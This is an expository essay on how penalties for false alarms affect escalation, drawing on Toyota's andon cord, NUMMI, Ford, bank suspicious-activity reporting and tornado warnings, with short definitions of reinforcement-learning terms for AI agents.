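# Penalties for false alarms and the loss of escalation, in organizations and in AI agent training

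## Toyota's line-stop system and the cost of a false alarm

Escalation means taking a problem, doubt or question to someone with more authority or information before continuing. Organizations that depend on it usually set up an escalation channel, which consists of an agreed way to raise problems, such as a cord or a reporting form, and the people who respond. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, now often have escalation channels too, typically a tool for asking the user questions.

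Some escalations turn out to be unnecessary and take up other people's time. Managers and researchers have long disagreed about how to treat the people who raise them. Some think any penalty teaches people to keep quiet about real problems too. Others think that without a penalty, the people who answer alarms will get more than they can handle. A similar concern applies to AI agents, because developers train them by rewarding some actions over others, and a reward for finishing the job may discourage stopping to ask.

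Much of the human side of this argument goes back to Toyota, whose assembly workers can signal a problem and stop the line if nobody solves it in time. Toyota calls the signal andon, a Japanese word for a paper lantern. The idea is older than the company's cars. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda built a power loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke, instead of weaving bad cloth until somebody noticed. Mark Graban, a consultant who writes about Toyota's methods, tried to trace the company's first andon in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* The best answer he found was an engine machining line, probably in the 1950s, where workers seem to have had a button rather than a cord.

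### How a call works

A worker on the line has about a minute to complete a fixed set of steps on each vehicle. A part that doesn't fit, an empty bin, or falling behind is reason enough to pull the cord. Workers should pull it even when they only suspect a problem, as Graban learned on a visit to Toyota City described in Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012).

The pull lights a numbered lamp on a large signboard and sets off a tune, but the line keeps moving. It stops only at the next "fixed position", the point at the end of one complete job, so that a supervisor has time to reach the station and help, according to a 1992 Toyota booklet that Graban quotes in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*, which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, puts that time at perhaps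 5 to 30 seconds.

The person who responds is a team leader, who is a worker with extra training in solving problems, not a manager. Liker, an emeritus professor at the University of Michigan and author of several books on Toyota, described the leader's decision in an interview for Lean Blog's *How Toyota Leaders React to Mistakes* (2024). If the leader can fix or contain the problem in the time left, a second pull on the cord cancels the stop and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line continues to the fixed position and stops there. By then everyone along it has finished a job, so nobody has to stop partway through a step and risk a new defect. Usually only one segment stops, because small stocks of vehicles between segments keep the next one busy for a few minutes.

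Toyota logs the pulls electronically. At the end of the shift, the team leader looks at which stations had the most pulls and works on the causes. If the team leader cannot solve a problem within five days, it goes to the group leader, the first level of real management.

Popular accounts often omit the delay between the pull and the stop. Willis (2015), for example, writes in *The Andon Cord* that every pull stops the line immediately. But according to Toyota UK, production at its plant pauses only if the leader doesn't resolve the problem within the worker's process time.

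The arrangement requires many team leaders. Liker gives one leader for every four or five workers as the ideal, while Graban noted roughly one for every eight in Toyota City. Leaders also train people and remove the causes of earlier calls, but they must be free to drop this work when a worker calls. Takehiko Harada, who wrote a book on Toyota's methods, warned against giving team leaders routine production work when no lamp was lit, which would leave the next worker to call waiting.

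Toyota also treats stopping the line as a duty. John Shook describes this in *How to Change a Culture*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. Toyota hired him in 1983 to help launch a joint plant with General Motors in California. Some General Motors people doubted that the plant's workers, who had a terrible reputation, should have the right to stop the line. Toyota answered that the workers would have the obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem.

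### When the worker was wrong

A low bar for calling means that some calls will be unnecessary. In the best-known account of how Toyota responds, Willis writes that the team leader arrives, thanks the worker before doing anything else, and asks how to help. Even a mistaken pull never gets a negative response.

This practice is well known but not well documented. Willis, who comes from information technology, tells the story second-hand in an article that also misdescribes how the line stops. Toyota's 1992 booklet describes the rope, the lamps and the supervisor's movements, but not how the supervisor should behave on arrival. Graban offers his own argument on that point, which is that the system works only where the team treats a false alarm as a good catch, and that the real test comes when the same worker has been wrong twice in a row. This is plausible and fits what others report about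 Toyota's habit of looking for causes before assigning blame, but Graban is an outsider describing good practice and does not record how leaders respond day to day to unnecessary pulls.

Workers still faced consequences for some mistakes. Shook recalls that the trainers at Toyota's Takaoka plant were hard on problems, and loudly and clearly called out people who repeated the same mistake. These were errors in the work, not needless calls for help.

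Workers were not automatically willing to raise an alarm, either. Fujio Cho, who ran Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, in its early years, was surprised to find workers there afraid to pull the cord, according to the notes to Liker's interview. Graban's guide in Toyota City thought the same reluctance was natural in Japan, where people value harmony and may cover up a problem rather than point it out.

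### The figures from Georgetown and Dearborn

Schifferes (2007) reported in *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC News article, that workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. He attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

The article is dated 27 February 2007. *2,000 vs. 2*, a Lean Blog post that Graban published the same month and has since expanded, quotes it at length. His later post *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* incorrectly dates the article to 2008, possibly because the surviving copy of the BBC page has sidebar links to 2008 motor shows.

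The numbers are less reliable than the date. Schifferes gives no source for either count. *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, by the manufacturing writer Jon Miller, cites the Georgetown plant's own virtual tour for a very different figure of 5,000 pulls a day, at a plant building 2,000 vehicles a day. Over a five-day week that makes 25,000 pulls, more than twelve times the BBC's number, or two and a half pulls per vehicle instead of one for every five vehicles. The two counts may cover different years or different parts of the plant. One of them may include the second pulls that team leaders use to cancel a stop, but that could at most double the total.

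Either way, Georgetown's workers pulled far more often than Dearborn's, and Ford is unlikely to have had a thousand times fewer problems. But these figures don't show how many faulty vehicles left either plant, or how many of the 2,000 weekly pulls were unnecessary. Miller also did not know how often the line actually stopped.

A change in the number of pulls is also hard to interpret. Willis retells a story from Mike Rother's book *Toyota Kata* in which pulls at one Toyota plant fell from 1,000 a shift to 700. The head of the company called everyone together to discuss the drop as a problem, because either workers were letting defects through or the plant had stopped pushing itself hard enough to expose new problems.

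Mistrust may be only part of the explanation for Dearborn. Liker told Graban that Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened and had created team leaders who had no station of their own, so they were free to answer calls. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare Dearborn with a sister plant that built similar trucks without such leaders, and would eliminate the role if the comparison did not show that it was worthwhile. Seniority rules also unsettled the teams by letting workers bid for one another's jobs. Liker believes the Dearborn approach would have worked given time, but admits that he cannot prove it.

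Ford had experience with the hardware. A 1931 book describes overhead cords with numbered signal lights at the company's River Rouge complex, also in Dearborn. According to the book, Ford expected workers to stop the conveyor when something went wrong, and a mechanic came if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes.

### When an alarm is worth raising

A false alarm is an escalation that turns out to have been unnecessary. A miss is a real problem that nobody escalated. The alarm threshold is how probable a problem must seem before someone escalates it.

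Suppose a worker sees something odd, and the probability that it is a real problem is p. A false alarm costs F. A miss costs L, which here means the extra loss from letting the problem through compared with catching it now. Raising the alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, since the cost F arises only if there was no problem. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of p × L. The alarm pays when

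(1 − p) × F < p × L

and a little rearrangement turns this into

p > F / (F + L).

The right-hand side is the alarm threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so both can be measured in dollars or both in minutes of lost production.

If F = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/51, so the firm should want to hear about anything with more than about a 2% chance of being a real problem. These numbers are invented, but a ratio of that order is easy to imagine where a false alarm means a short walk for a team leader and a miss means taking a finished car apart.

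At such a threshold, an alarm system that works well can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose workers raise ten alarms, each with a 10% chance of being warranted. On average, nine are false and cost a total of 9, and one is warranted and saves 50, for a net gain of 41. A manager who looked only at the error rate would see workers who were wrong nine times out of ten, and might well try to reduce the false alarms.

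Toyota keeps F small by delaying the stop until the fixed position, so most calls take a few seconds of a leader's attention and no production is lost. Stopping the line costs far more, so it calls for a higher threshold. In Graban's guide, the leader's choice in a bad case is between losing $1 million now by stopping and losing $10 million later by not stopping. The stop costs $1 million whether or not the problem is real, so catching a real one saves a net $9 million, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The worker can therefore call for help on a faint suspicion and leave the decision to stop the line to a leader who has looked more closely.

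*An analysis of line‐stop strategy in just‐in‐time manufacturing* (1995) modeled expected total cost for the whole factory and argued for stopping the line rather than sending defects to a separate repair station. But a worker decides whether to pull the cord, and the consequences for the worker differ from those for the factory.

In the piece on the 1992 booklet, Graban describes the consequences for a worker deciding whether to pull the cord. Pulling it lights a lamp with the worker's station number and brings a supervisor over, and the worker is then associated with whatever happens next. A worker who doesn't pull it goes home at the usual time, and any defect turns up later, somewhere else, with no one in particular held responsible.

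Suppose a worker loses 4 from a reprimand for a false alarm but only 1 from a miss, because misses are seldom traced to the person who let them through. The worker's threshold for calling is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the probability of a problem is between 2% and 80%, the firm would want to hear about it, but the worker will not report it. At even odds, the worker's expected loss is 2 from calling and 0.5 from staying silent, so even an honest, diligent worker says nothing. The firm's expected loss from that silence is 25.

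To lower the worker's threshold to its own 2%, the firm would have to cut the worker's penalty for a false alarm to one fiftieth of the penalty for a miss, or 0.02 if the penalty for a miss is 1. Thanking workers for every pull, whether or not there was a problem, brings the penalty to about zero, which is close enough as long as nobody pulls the cord just to be thanked. The firm could also keep the reprimand at 4 and raise the worker's penalty for a miss to 200, but it would then have to trace misses to the workers who kept quiet, and often it can't.

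F stays at 1 only while team leaders have time to spare, and it rises once calls come in faster than they can answer them. The simple rule also ignores that a warranted alarm may have bad consequences for the worker. Shook saw a case at a plant outside Detroit in 1995. A worker fitted the wrong part to a car and realized it at once, but the car had already moved on. The nearest button was about 30 paces away, and pressing it would have shut down the entire line and brought a supervisor whose help the worker probably would not have liked. The worker did nothing, despite knowing that the problem was real. If owning up is worse for a person than keeping quiet, no probability that the problem is real is high enough to make them raise the alarm, and a promise never to punish false alarms does not change that.

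### Punishment and extinction

In learning theory, a reprimand for a false alarm is a punishment, an unpleasant consequence that weakens the behavior it follows. The effect may be quick. In *Psychological Safety*, Graban (2024) makes the reasonable guess that a Toyota worker who moved to another company and got yelled at for stopping the line might never pull the cord there again.

People also stop calling when nobody responds, even if nobody punishes them for calling. This is extinction, the fading of a behavior that no longer brings a reward. The reward for a call is that someone comes and the problem gets fixed. Graban has seen a hospital install a "stop the line" procedure for patient safety and then route it to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. In an anonymous 2019 review, a logistics worker at a truck plant in West Virginia described team leaders so busy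 covering empty stations that they were not really available to step in.

The threshold rule can account for this by adding q, the chance that a warranted call gets a useful response. The expected benefit of calling shrinks from p × L to p × q × L, and the threshold becomes F / (F + q × L). Suppose a worker's penalty for a false alarm, F, is only 0.1, a moment's awkwardness, and the loss from a miss, L, is 1. If help always comes, the threshold is about 9%. If help comes one time in ten, the threshold rises to 50%, even though the penalty for a false alarm is the same.

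Punishment and extinction look alike from outside because both leave a cord that hardly anyone pulls, but they need different remedies. Forbidding reprimands does not help workers whose calls go unanswered, and adding team leaders will not help much if they arrive angry. Either or both could explain Dearborn's two pulls a week.

### Terms from the training of AI agents

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries many courses of action and those that score higher become more likely. A developer might give a model a faulty program to repair, let it make several attempts and score each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that the moves in better attempts come up more often. In many methods, an attempt counts as better if it scores above the average for the same task, and the difference between its score and that average is called its advantage. A move that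 tends to turn up in low-scoring attempts becomes rarer, even if no one intended to discourage it.

A completion reward is a training score that depends only on whether the model finished the task correctly. In the repair example, the model might get 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not. Even a sensible question to the user adds nothing to the score by itself. If the model's question ends the attempt with the program still broken, the score is 0, the same as for a botched repair. If the user answers and the model continues, the question affects the score only if the answer changes whether the program passes.

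An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task among other agents. To modernize a large program, for example, it might assign one agent to each module and then combine their results.

A subagent is an agent that receives one of those parts and reports back. It often can't contact the user directly, so the orchestrator's role is roughly that of the team leader on an assembly line. The harness, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a way to reach the user, determines whether a subagent can ask the orchestrator a question partway through the job or can only report at the end.

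## The case for never penalizing an honest false alarm

Some managers and safety researchers think that nobody should be penalized for an honest false alarm, meaning one raised by a person who really did suspect a problem. They don't deny that false alarms do harm. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who led the development of Toyota's production system, wrote that stopping the line causes a great loss, but he thought the loss was useful because it forces managers to ask why workers keep stopping and to remove the reasons. *Taiichi Ohno's workplace management*, Jagger's blog post of excerpts from Ohno's book, quotes that passage and his better-known remark that a production line that never stops "is either excellent or terrible".

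Ohno wanted it to be easy for workers to stop production. Miller's *Gemba Keiei Chapter 22* reports that he told assembly workers at Toyota's Motomachi plant to shut the machines off if they felt tired. A team leader or supervisor then had to work out what was tiring them. The president of one company Ohno advised complained that Ohno only taught them how to stop making things.

A handbook that Toyota (1973) wrote for its suppliers gives the example of a worker who needs 70 seconds for a job on a line that allows 60. If the worker believes that the line must never stop, ten seconds' worth of work gets left out. The handbook tells workers to keep a normal pace and let the line stop for ten seconds every cycle until supervisors and technicians have improved the job enough to fit into 60 seconds. A penalty for stopping would fall on the worker, who can't redesign the job and could most easily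 avoid the penalty by skipping some of the work.

The principle had limits even at Toyota. In a talk included in *The Birth of Lean* (Shimokawa and Fujimoto, 2009), one of the people who shaped the company points out that painting doesn't allow for stopping the line, so it needs other ways of bringing problems to light.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take interpersonal risks, such as asking for help or admitting a mistake. Raising an alarm is one such risk, because a person who turns out to be wrong has interrupted somebody and may look incompetent. Edmondson surveyed and observed 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer and found that teams with more psychological safety asked for help, sought feedback and discussed errors more. This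 is a correlation, and teams may also come to feel safer because asking has gone well for them.

### How one reprimand can quiet a plant

A penalty for a false alarm first affects the person who receives it. Under the threshold rule, a worker who expects a reprimand for being wrong waits until a problem seems more likely before reporting it.

Coworkers learn from the reprimand too. Everyone near an andon board knows who called and can see what happened next. Teams at NUMMI, the California plant that Toyota ran jointly with General Motors, had five to seven members and a leader, so one reprimand could deter half a dozen people who had never raised a false alarm. A supervisor who means to correct one careless worker may make the rest of the team hesitate to call as well.

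People can also carry the habit into a new job. In his MIT Sloan Management Review article, Shook describes six young GM managers at NUMMI who worked under Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota manager who ran production control. Whenever Uchikawa asked how things were going, they answered "No problem!" because the last thing they wanted was their boss looking into their problems. Shook doesn't mention Uchikawa punishing any of them for bad news, so they had probably learned this answer before they met him.

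### The hot stove effect

People who stop raising alarms also stop finding out whether their alarms would have been worthwhile. The organizational theorists Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that ordinary learning can produce the caution and resistance to change that observers often attribute to a person's temperament or an organization's culture. Learners repeat what has worked, so they collect little new information about anything that went badly at first.

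As a result, underestimates last longer than overestimates. People who overrate an option keep choosing it and discover their error, while people who underrate it avoid it and never find out. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to people who choose a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it altogether.

Suppose that 30% of a worker's alarms are warranted and that each alarm is independent of the last. The team leader criticizes every false alarm, and the worker gives up after three criticized false alarms in a row. The chance that the first three are all false is

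0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

so about 34% of workers give up on their first three alarms. Yet if a false alarm costs the firm 1 and a miss costs it 50, the average alarm is worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 1 = 14.3. These workers have abandoned a channel that was well worth using.

Workers whose first three alarms all prove false may reasonably conclude that their suspicions are worthless. They then stop raising alarms, so they never learn that 30% of their suspicions are warranted. Early good luck misleads workers for less time. About 2.7% find that their first three alarms are all warranted and may overrate their own judgment, but they keep raising alarms and soon correct their view when some prove false.

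Most workers who get past their first three alarms still stop raising them eventually, because three false alarms in a row can come at any time. About 86% of all workers have stopped by their tenth alarm. The average worker raises 6.4 alarms before stopping, and about 1.9 of those catch a real problem.

Real people don't follow a rule this rigid, and Denrell and March were modeling learning in general, not alarms. The worker may be right to expect criticism for the next false alarm, but is wrong about how much the calls are worth. If the leader doesn't criticize false alarms, a run of them gives the worker much less reason to stop calling, and the warranted calls keep coming.

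Toyota's Takaoka plant seems to work this way. During a visit that Mark Graban described on Lean Blog, workers pulled the cords almost constantly, but he saw the line stop only once. Most of the time, the team leader either solved the problem or found that there wasn't one.

### Why managers mistake quiet for quality

A manager looking at a signboard can't tell a station with no problems from one where nobody reports them. This is why Ohno thought a line that never stopped could be either excellent or terrible. If the calls stop after a reprimand, the manager may conclude that the reprimand worked, since the line runs longer with fewer interruptions. When the defects turn up later, the manager has little to connect them with the missing calls.

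Edmondson came across this problem in an earlier study of drug errors in eight hospital nursing units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected the better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. She attributed this to nurses in those units being more willing to report and discuss mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but the result shows how a manager who ranked units by recorded errors could reward those that hid the most errors.

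Uchikawa eventually lost patience with his six managers and exploded, "No problem is problem!" He told them that seeing problems was a manager's job.

### Fremont before and after NUMMI

The best-known test of these ideas took place in Fremont, California. GM closed its assembly plant there in 1982, and it reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Toyota ran the production system, and most of the workers came from the old plant.

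GM's rule had been never to stop the line. Managers believed that workers would stop it all the time to get a free break, according to a *This American Life* radio documentary quoted in *NUMMI* (Unangst, 2018). Hundreds of badly assembled cars, some missing parts, stood in the lots outside GM's plants, waiting for repair.

*Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* includes a worker's account of raising a problem under that rule. Its researchers, five faculty members and graduate students from UCLA, worked on NUMMI's assembly line for four months, starting in October 1989. One team member told them about noticing a missing bolt at GM and calling the supervisor over. The supervisor answered, "What's the matter with you boy, you goin' to buy it? Move it!"

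Toyota trained NUMMI's team leaders and supervisors at Takaoka. When Shook's group asked the trainees what they would most like to take home, the answer was always the ability to solve problems without looking for someone to blame. Toyota's trainers taught them to ask "why" five times to find the cause of a problem, while the trainees said they were used to the "five whos" back home.

The plant improved quickly. Shook reports that absenteeism fell from over 20% to a steady 2%, and that quality went from the worst in GM to the best within a year. Adler's *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992), based mainly on interviews with workers, managers and union officials, gives similar absenteeism figures of about 25% before and 2.5% after. Within two years NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Workers filed only about 30 grievances in its first four years. Sources disagree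 on the backlog of grievances when GM closed the plant, which Adler puts at over 700 and the UCLA researchers at more than 6,000.

Shook attributes the change to a new production and management system with "the exact same workers", but only about a third of the laid-off workers came back. GM had laid off 5,700 people when it closed the plant, and NUMMI hired 2,200 hourly workers over 20 months, about 85% of them from the old plant. Every applicant had to pass a three-day assessment. Comparable union jobs had become very scarce in the area, so the people who returned had a strong reason to make the new plant work.

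Toyota also changed much more than the response to alarms. NUMMI replaced more than 80 job classifications for production workers with one, and let teams help set the standards for their own work. In its 1985 union contract, it promised no layoffs unless economic conditions threatened the company's long-term survival. In 1988 the plant ran at less than 60% of capacity and still laid nobody off. Any of these changes could have made workers more willing to expose problems. This is especially true of the promise about layoffs, since pointing out wasted effort is risky when a colleague may lose a job as a result.

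Labor Notes, a publication for union activists, called most of the success story a myth. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter had described the system in 1988 as "management by stress". On their account, managers treat a line without any calls as a sign of slack and speed it up or remove workers until the calls resume. A worker could then have good reason to dread the system even if nobody ever reprimanded anyone for a false alarm. Adler found that everyone agreed they worked harder than at GM, but nobody disputed that workers preferred NUMMI, and even most of the critics he interviewed wanted to fix the system rather than abolish it.

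NUMMI is good evidence against GM's belief that workers who could stop the line would do so to avoid work, but it is weaker evidence about penalties for false alarms. The supervisor in the bolt story rebuked a worker whose alarm was warranted, and none of these accounts compares how often workers raised unnecessary alarms before and after the change.

Graban saw a similar change as a young engineer at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, in the mid-1990s. He recalls on Lean Blog that a new manager, Larry Spiegel, who had learned Toyota's methods at NUMMI, told 800 employees that the era of blaming workers was over. Within a few years the plant rose from among the worst to the top quartile. But a manager who makes that promise probably changes many other things too, and Graban believes such improvements tend to fade once the person behind them leaves.

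### Ford up to 2026

Workers at Ford's Dearborn truck plant reportedly pulled the cord only twice a week in 2007, and the company's executives had also been keeping quiet about problems. The journalist Bryce Hoffman tells the story in *American Icon* (2012). Alan Mulally became chief executive in 2006, when Ford was heading for a loss of billions of dollars, yet the executives' weekly status charts were nearly all green. Then Mark Fields, who ran the business in the Americas, showed a red chart for a troubled vehicle launch. Mulally applauded, and other executives soon started showing their own problems. But Fields was right about his launch, so the story doesn't show how Mulally would have treated a false alarm.

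Evidence about Ford's assembly workers since then is thin. Graban read about sixty anonymous employee reviews from Ford plants in Louisville, Kansas City and Wayne, Michigan, most of them from the previous two years. A Louisville assembly worker wrote in December 2025 that "the line doesn't stop" and that only numbers mattered. In June 2026 a worker at the Michigan plant described doing whatever it took to keep the line running. Another Louisville worker complained of standing around while the line was down for maintenance, so it does stop when equipment fails. Graban points out that sixty reviews, mostly about pay, schedules and supervisors, can't establish how the plants operate.

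Ford's quality record over the same period is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. By July 2025 Ford had issued 90 recalls that year, more than any carmaker had ever issued in a full year. But in June 2026 it ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of initial quality, up from tenth a year earlier. Ford credited a "culture change" that emphasized the role of human workers.

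Jim Farley, Ford's current chief executive, told Noble (2026), in *Q&A*, that he used to meet local union leaders on his plant visits to find out whether production mattered more than quality. In forty years in the industry, he had seen Ford's commitment to quality rise and fall about four times, and he now wanted to know whether the latest improvement would last through a change of management. He talked about problem-solving and operators redesigning their own workstations, but not about stopping the line.

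If the reviews are representative, Ford reached the top of the survey while some workers still felt that they couldn't stop the line. That would count against Ohno's view, but the survey counts problems that new owners report, so a company can also do well by catching and repairing defects before the cars leave the plant. Such repairs are expensive. In 2024 Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that a company with a large enough backlog of faulty vehicles has to stop the whole plant and fix them.

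### Honest error and recklessness

If false alarms carry no penalty, some people may stop checking before they raise an alarm, and a few may raise one just to get a break. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, addressed this worry in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued for a "just culture", in which people can report errors and problems without fear but know that some behavior is still unacceptable. He opposed a complete amnesty because he thought that a small number of acts deserve punishment, and that coworkers would lose faith in a system that left them unpunished.

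Reason separated the two by asking whether the person meant to do harm or knowingly broke a rule that was workable in practice. He also used a substitution test. If colleagues with similar training would probably have done the same in that situation, blaming the individual achieves nothing, and the organization should change the situation.

This is easy to apply to alarms in simple cases. A worker who hears an odd grinding noise and pulls the cord should face no penalty if the noise turns out to be normal for a new tool, because most coworkers would have pulled it too. They all need to learn how the tool sounds. The same defense doesn't cover a worker who invents a fault every afternoon to get a cigarette break.

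Many cases fall between these. A worker who stopped the line because of tiredness was shirking by GM's standards but doing what Ohno asked at Motomachi. Carelessness can be just as hard to identify. In its 1973 handbook, Toyota warned inspectors not to accept "I was careless" as the cause of an assembly mistake, because the parts may have been out of order, the stop button too far away or the instructions hard to read.

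A long run of false alarms is weaker evidence of abuse than it seems. If only 10% of alarms at a station are warranted, which can still be worthwhile for the firm, an honest and competent worker has a 35% chance of raising ten false alarms in a row. A manager who doesn't know that rate could easily mistake bad luck for abuse.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct rather than discover it by investigating. They usually draw it after they know how things turned out, and it matters a great deal who they are. Once everyone knows that an alarm was false, the reasons for raising it look weaker than they did at the time. A supervisor who has just missed a production target because the alarm stopped work is also badly placed to judge whether the worker was reckless.

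Managers seem to blame people far more often than they think is justified. In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, Edmondson wrote that when she asks executives how many of their organizations' failures are truly blameworthy, they usually say about 2% to 5%. When she asks how many are treated as blameworthy, they say 70% to 90%. These are informal guesses about failures of every kind, but they suggest that an honest worker can't count on being judged fairly.

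Even occasional mistakes of this sort can keep people quiet. The worker in the earlier example, who lost 4 from a reprimand for any false alarm and 1 from a miss, called only when a problem seemed at least 80% likely. Now suppose that the boss tries to punish only reckless alarms, but misjudges one honest false alarm in twenty. The expected penalty for an honest false alarm falls to 0.2, which lowers the worker's threshold to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%. But the firm wants to hear about anything above 2%. To lower the threshold that far, the boss could misjudge no more than about one honest false alarm in 200. Few managers are that accurate, so a firm that punishes reckless alarms would do better to act only on blatant abuse.

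## The case for putting a price on false alarms

If a boss almost never punishes false alarms, a worker loses almost nothing by raising one, but answering it still takes someone's time. Supporters of penalties argue that workers will then raise too many alarms, and the people who answer them will fall behind or stop paying attention. Once everyone ignores the channel, it is no more useful than if nobody used it. The penalty could be a small fee that everyone knows about in advance, rather than a reprimand.

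### An office that can read 100 reports a day

Suppose an office can read 100 reports a day. It receives 1,000, of which 20 describe real cases, and it can't tell which before reading them. It reads a tenth of them and catches about 2 real cases. If the senders become choosier and submit only 100 reports, 15 of them real, the office can read them all and catch all 15.

Precision is the share of alarms that were warranted, and recall is the share of real problems that someone reported. The more selective senders increased precision from 2% to 15% and lowered recall from 100% to 75%. They did not report five real problems, but the office still caught over seven times as many real problems as before.

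Once the office is full, every extra report pushes another one out. If the pile holds N reports and K of them are real, the office catches 100 × K/N on average. One more report, with probability p of being real, changes that to

100 × (K + p)/(N + 1),

which is an improvement only if p > K/N. In other words, the new report has to be more likely to be real than the average report already in the pile. For the choosy senders' pile, that means more than 15%. A worker with a 5% suspicion should speak up if a team leader is free to look, since the firm in the earlier example wanted to hear about anything above 2%. Sent to this office, the same suspicion slightly lowers the number of real cases caught. The sender has no reason to notice, because the report that goes unread is usually somebody else's.

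The example assumes that the office can't sort the pile. If a quick glance could rule out half the reports without losing any real ones, the number of real reports the office catches would double to 4. Senders could also mark their most urgent reports, but this works only if they are honest. When software companies and projects pay for reports of security flaws, reporters have an incentive to exaggerate. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, quotes a complaint that every report arrives labeled critical.

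### Why banks report too much

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains how a whole reporting system can fail this way. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. One bank reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

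In Takáts's model, a bank monitors a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can then file a report or not, but it can't convey how suspicious the transaction looks. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and decides how hard to investigate.

Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of every 10,000 transfers are laundering, and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time for both laundering and legitimate transfers. The bank will find 1,160 transfers suspicious, of which 180, or about 16%, are laundering. Of the 8,840 that look clean, 20, or about 0.23%, are laundering. Suppose also that filing a report costs the bank $50, and that the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering laundering the bank didn't report.

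For a transfer that looks clean, the bank's expected fine is 0.23% × 10% × the fine. This passes $50 when the fine reaches about $221,000. Below that level, the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, but above it, the bank saves money by reporting all 10,000. The government then learns nothing from the reports, because it already knew that 2% of the transfers are laundering.

A very low fine doesn't work either. If monitoring costs $10 per transfer, a fine below about $8,800 gives the bank no reason to monitor. As the fine increases, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that raising a tax rate too far reduces tax revenue.

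His first remedy is to lower the fine, and he also suggests a "safe harbor", a period in which banks with a good reporting record face no fines. Both reduce a penalty for misses, so opponents of penalties could accept them. His other remedy is a fee for every report. With a fine of $300,000, the expected fine on a clean-looking transfer is about $68. An $18 fee raises the cost of filing to the same $68, just enough to stop the bank from reporting that transfer. The expected fine on a suspicious transfer is over $4,600, so the bank will still report those. The fee is meant to make banks choosier, so the government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole.

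In the model, the fine should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and a bank that stays silent is already more likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery doubles to 20%, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything drops to about $110,000. The Patriot Act, the American security law passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks, raised fines, which Takáts thought was an intuitive but mistaken response.

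The American figures fit the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports filed by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in 1997–2000 and by about 45,000 a year in 2001–2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 the agency that collects the reports worried that banks had come to believe the way to stay out of trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious.

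But these are national totals, and prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reports. Investigators can also use a report even if it never leads to a money laundering charge. Takáts called the evidence scattered and offered his remedies as suggestions for debate.

Evidence from individual banks is less favorable to him. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money laundering authority to compare banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action after the inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the model, which predicts that pressure improves reporting up to a point, but it suggests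 that Italian banks had not reached that point, so a fee might have suppressed useful reports.

The same test applies to any channel. A penalty for false alarms helps when senders report things that aren't worth a listener's time. The assembly worker in the earlier example made the opposite mistake by keeping quiet until a problem seemed 80% likely, and a penalty would make that worse.

### Do listeners stop believing alarms?

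The office in the example catches few cases even though its staff give full attention to every report they can read. Repeated false alarms may do further damage if listeners stop believing alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and they have tested it most directly in studies of tornado warnings and air traffic control.

About three out of four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

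This effect is large, but it doesn't mean that forecasters should issue fewer warnings. The study found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. It concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

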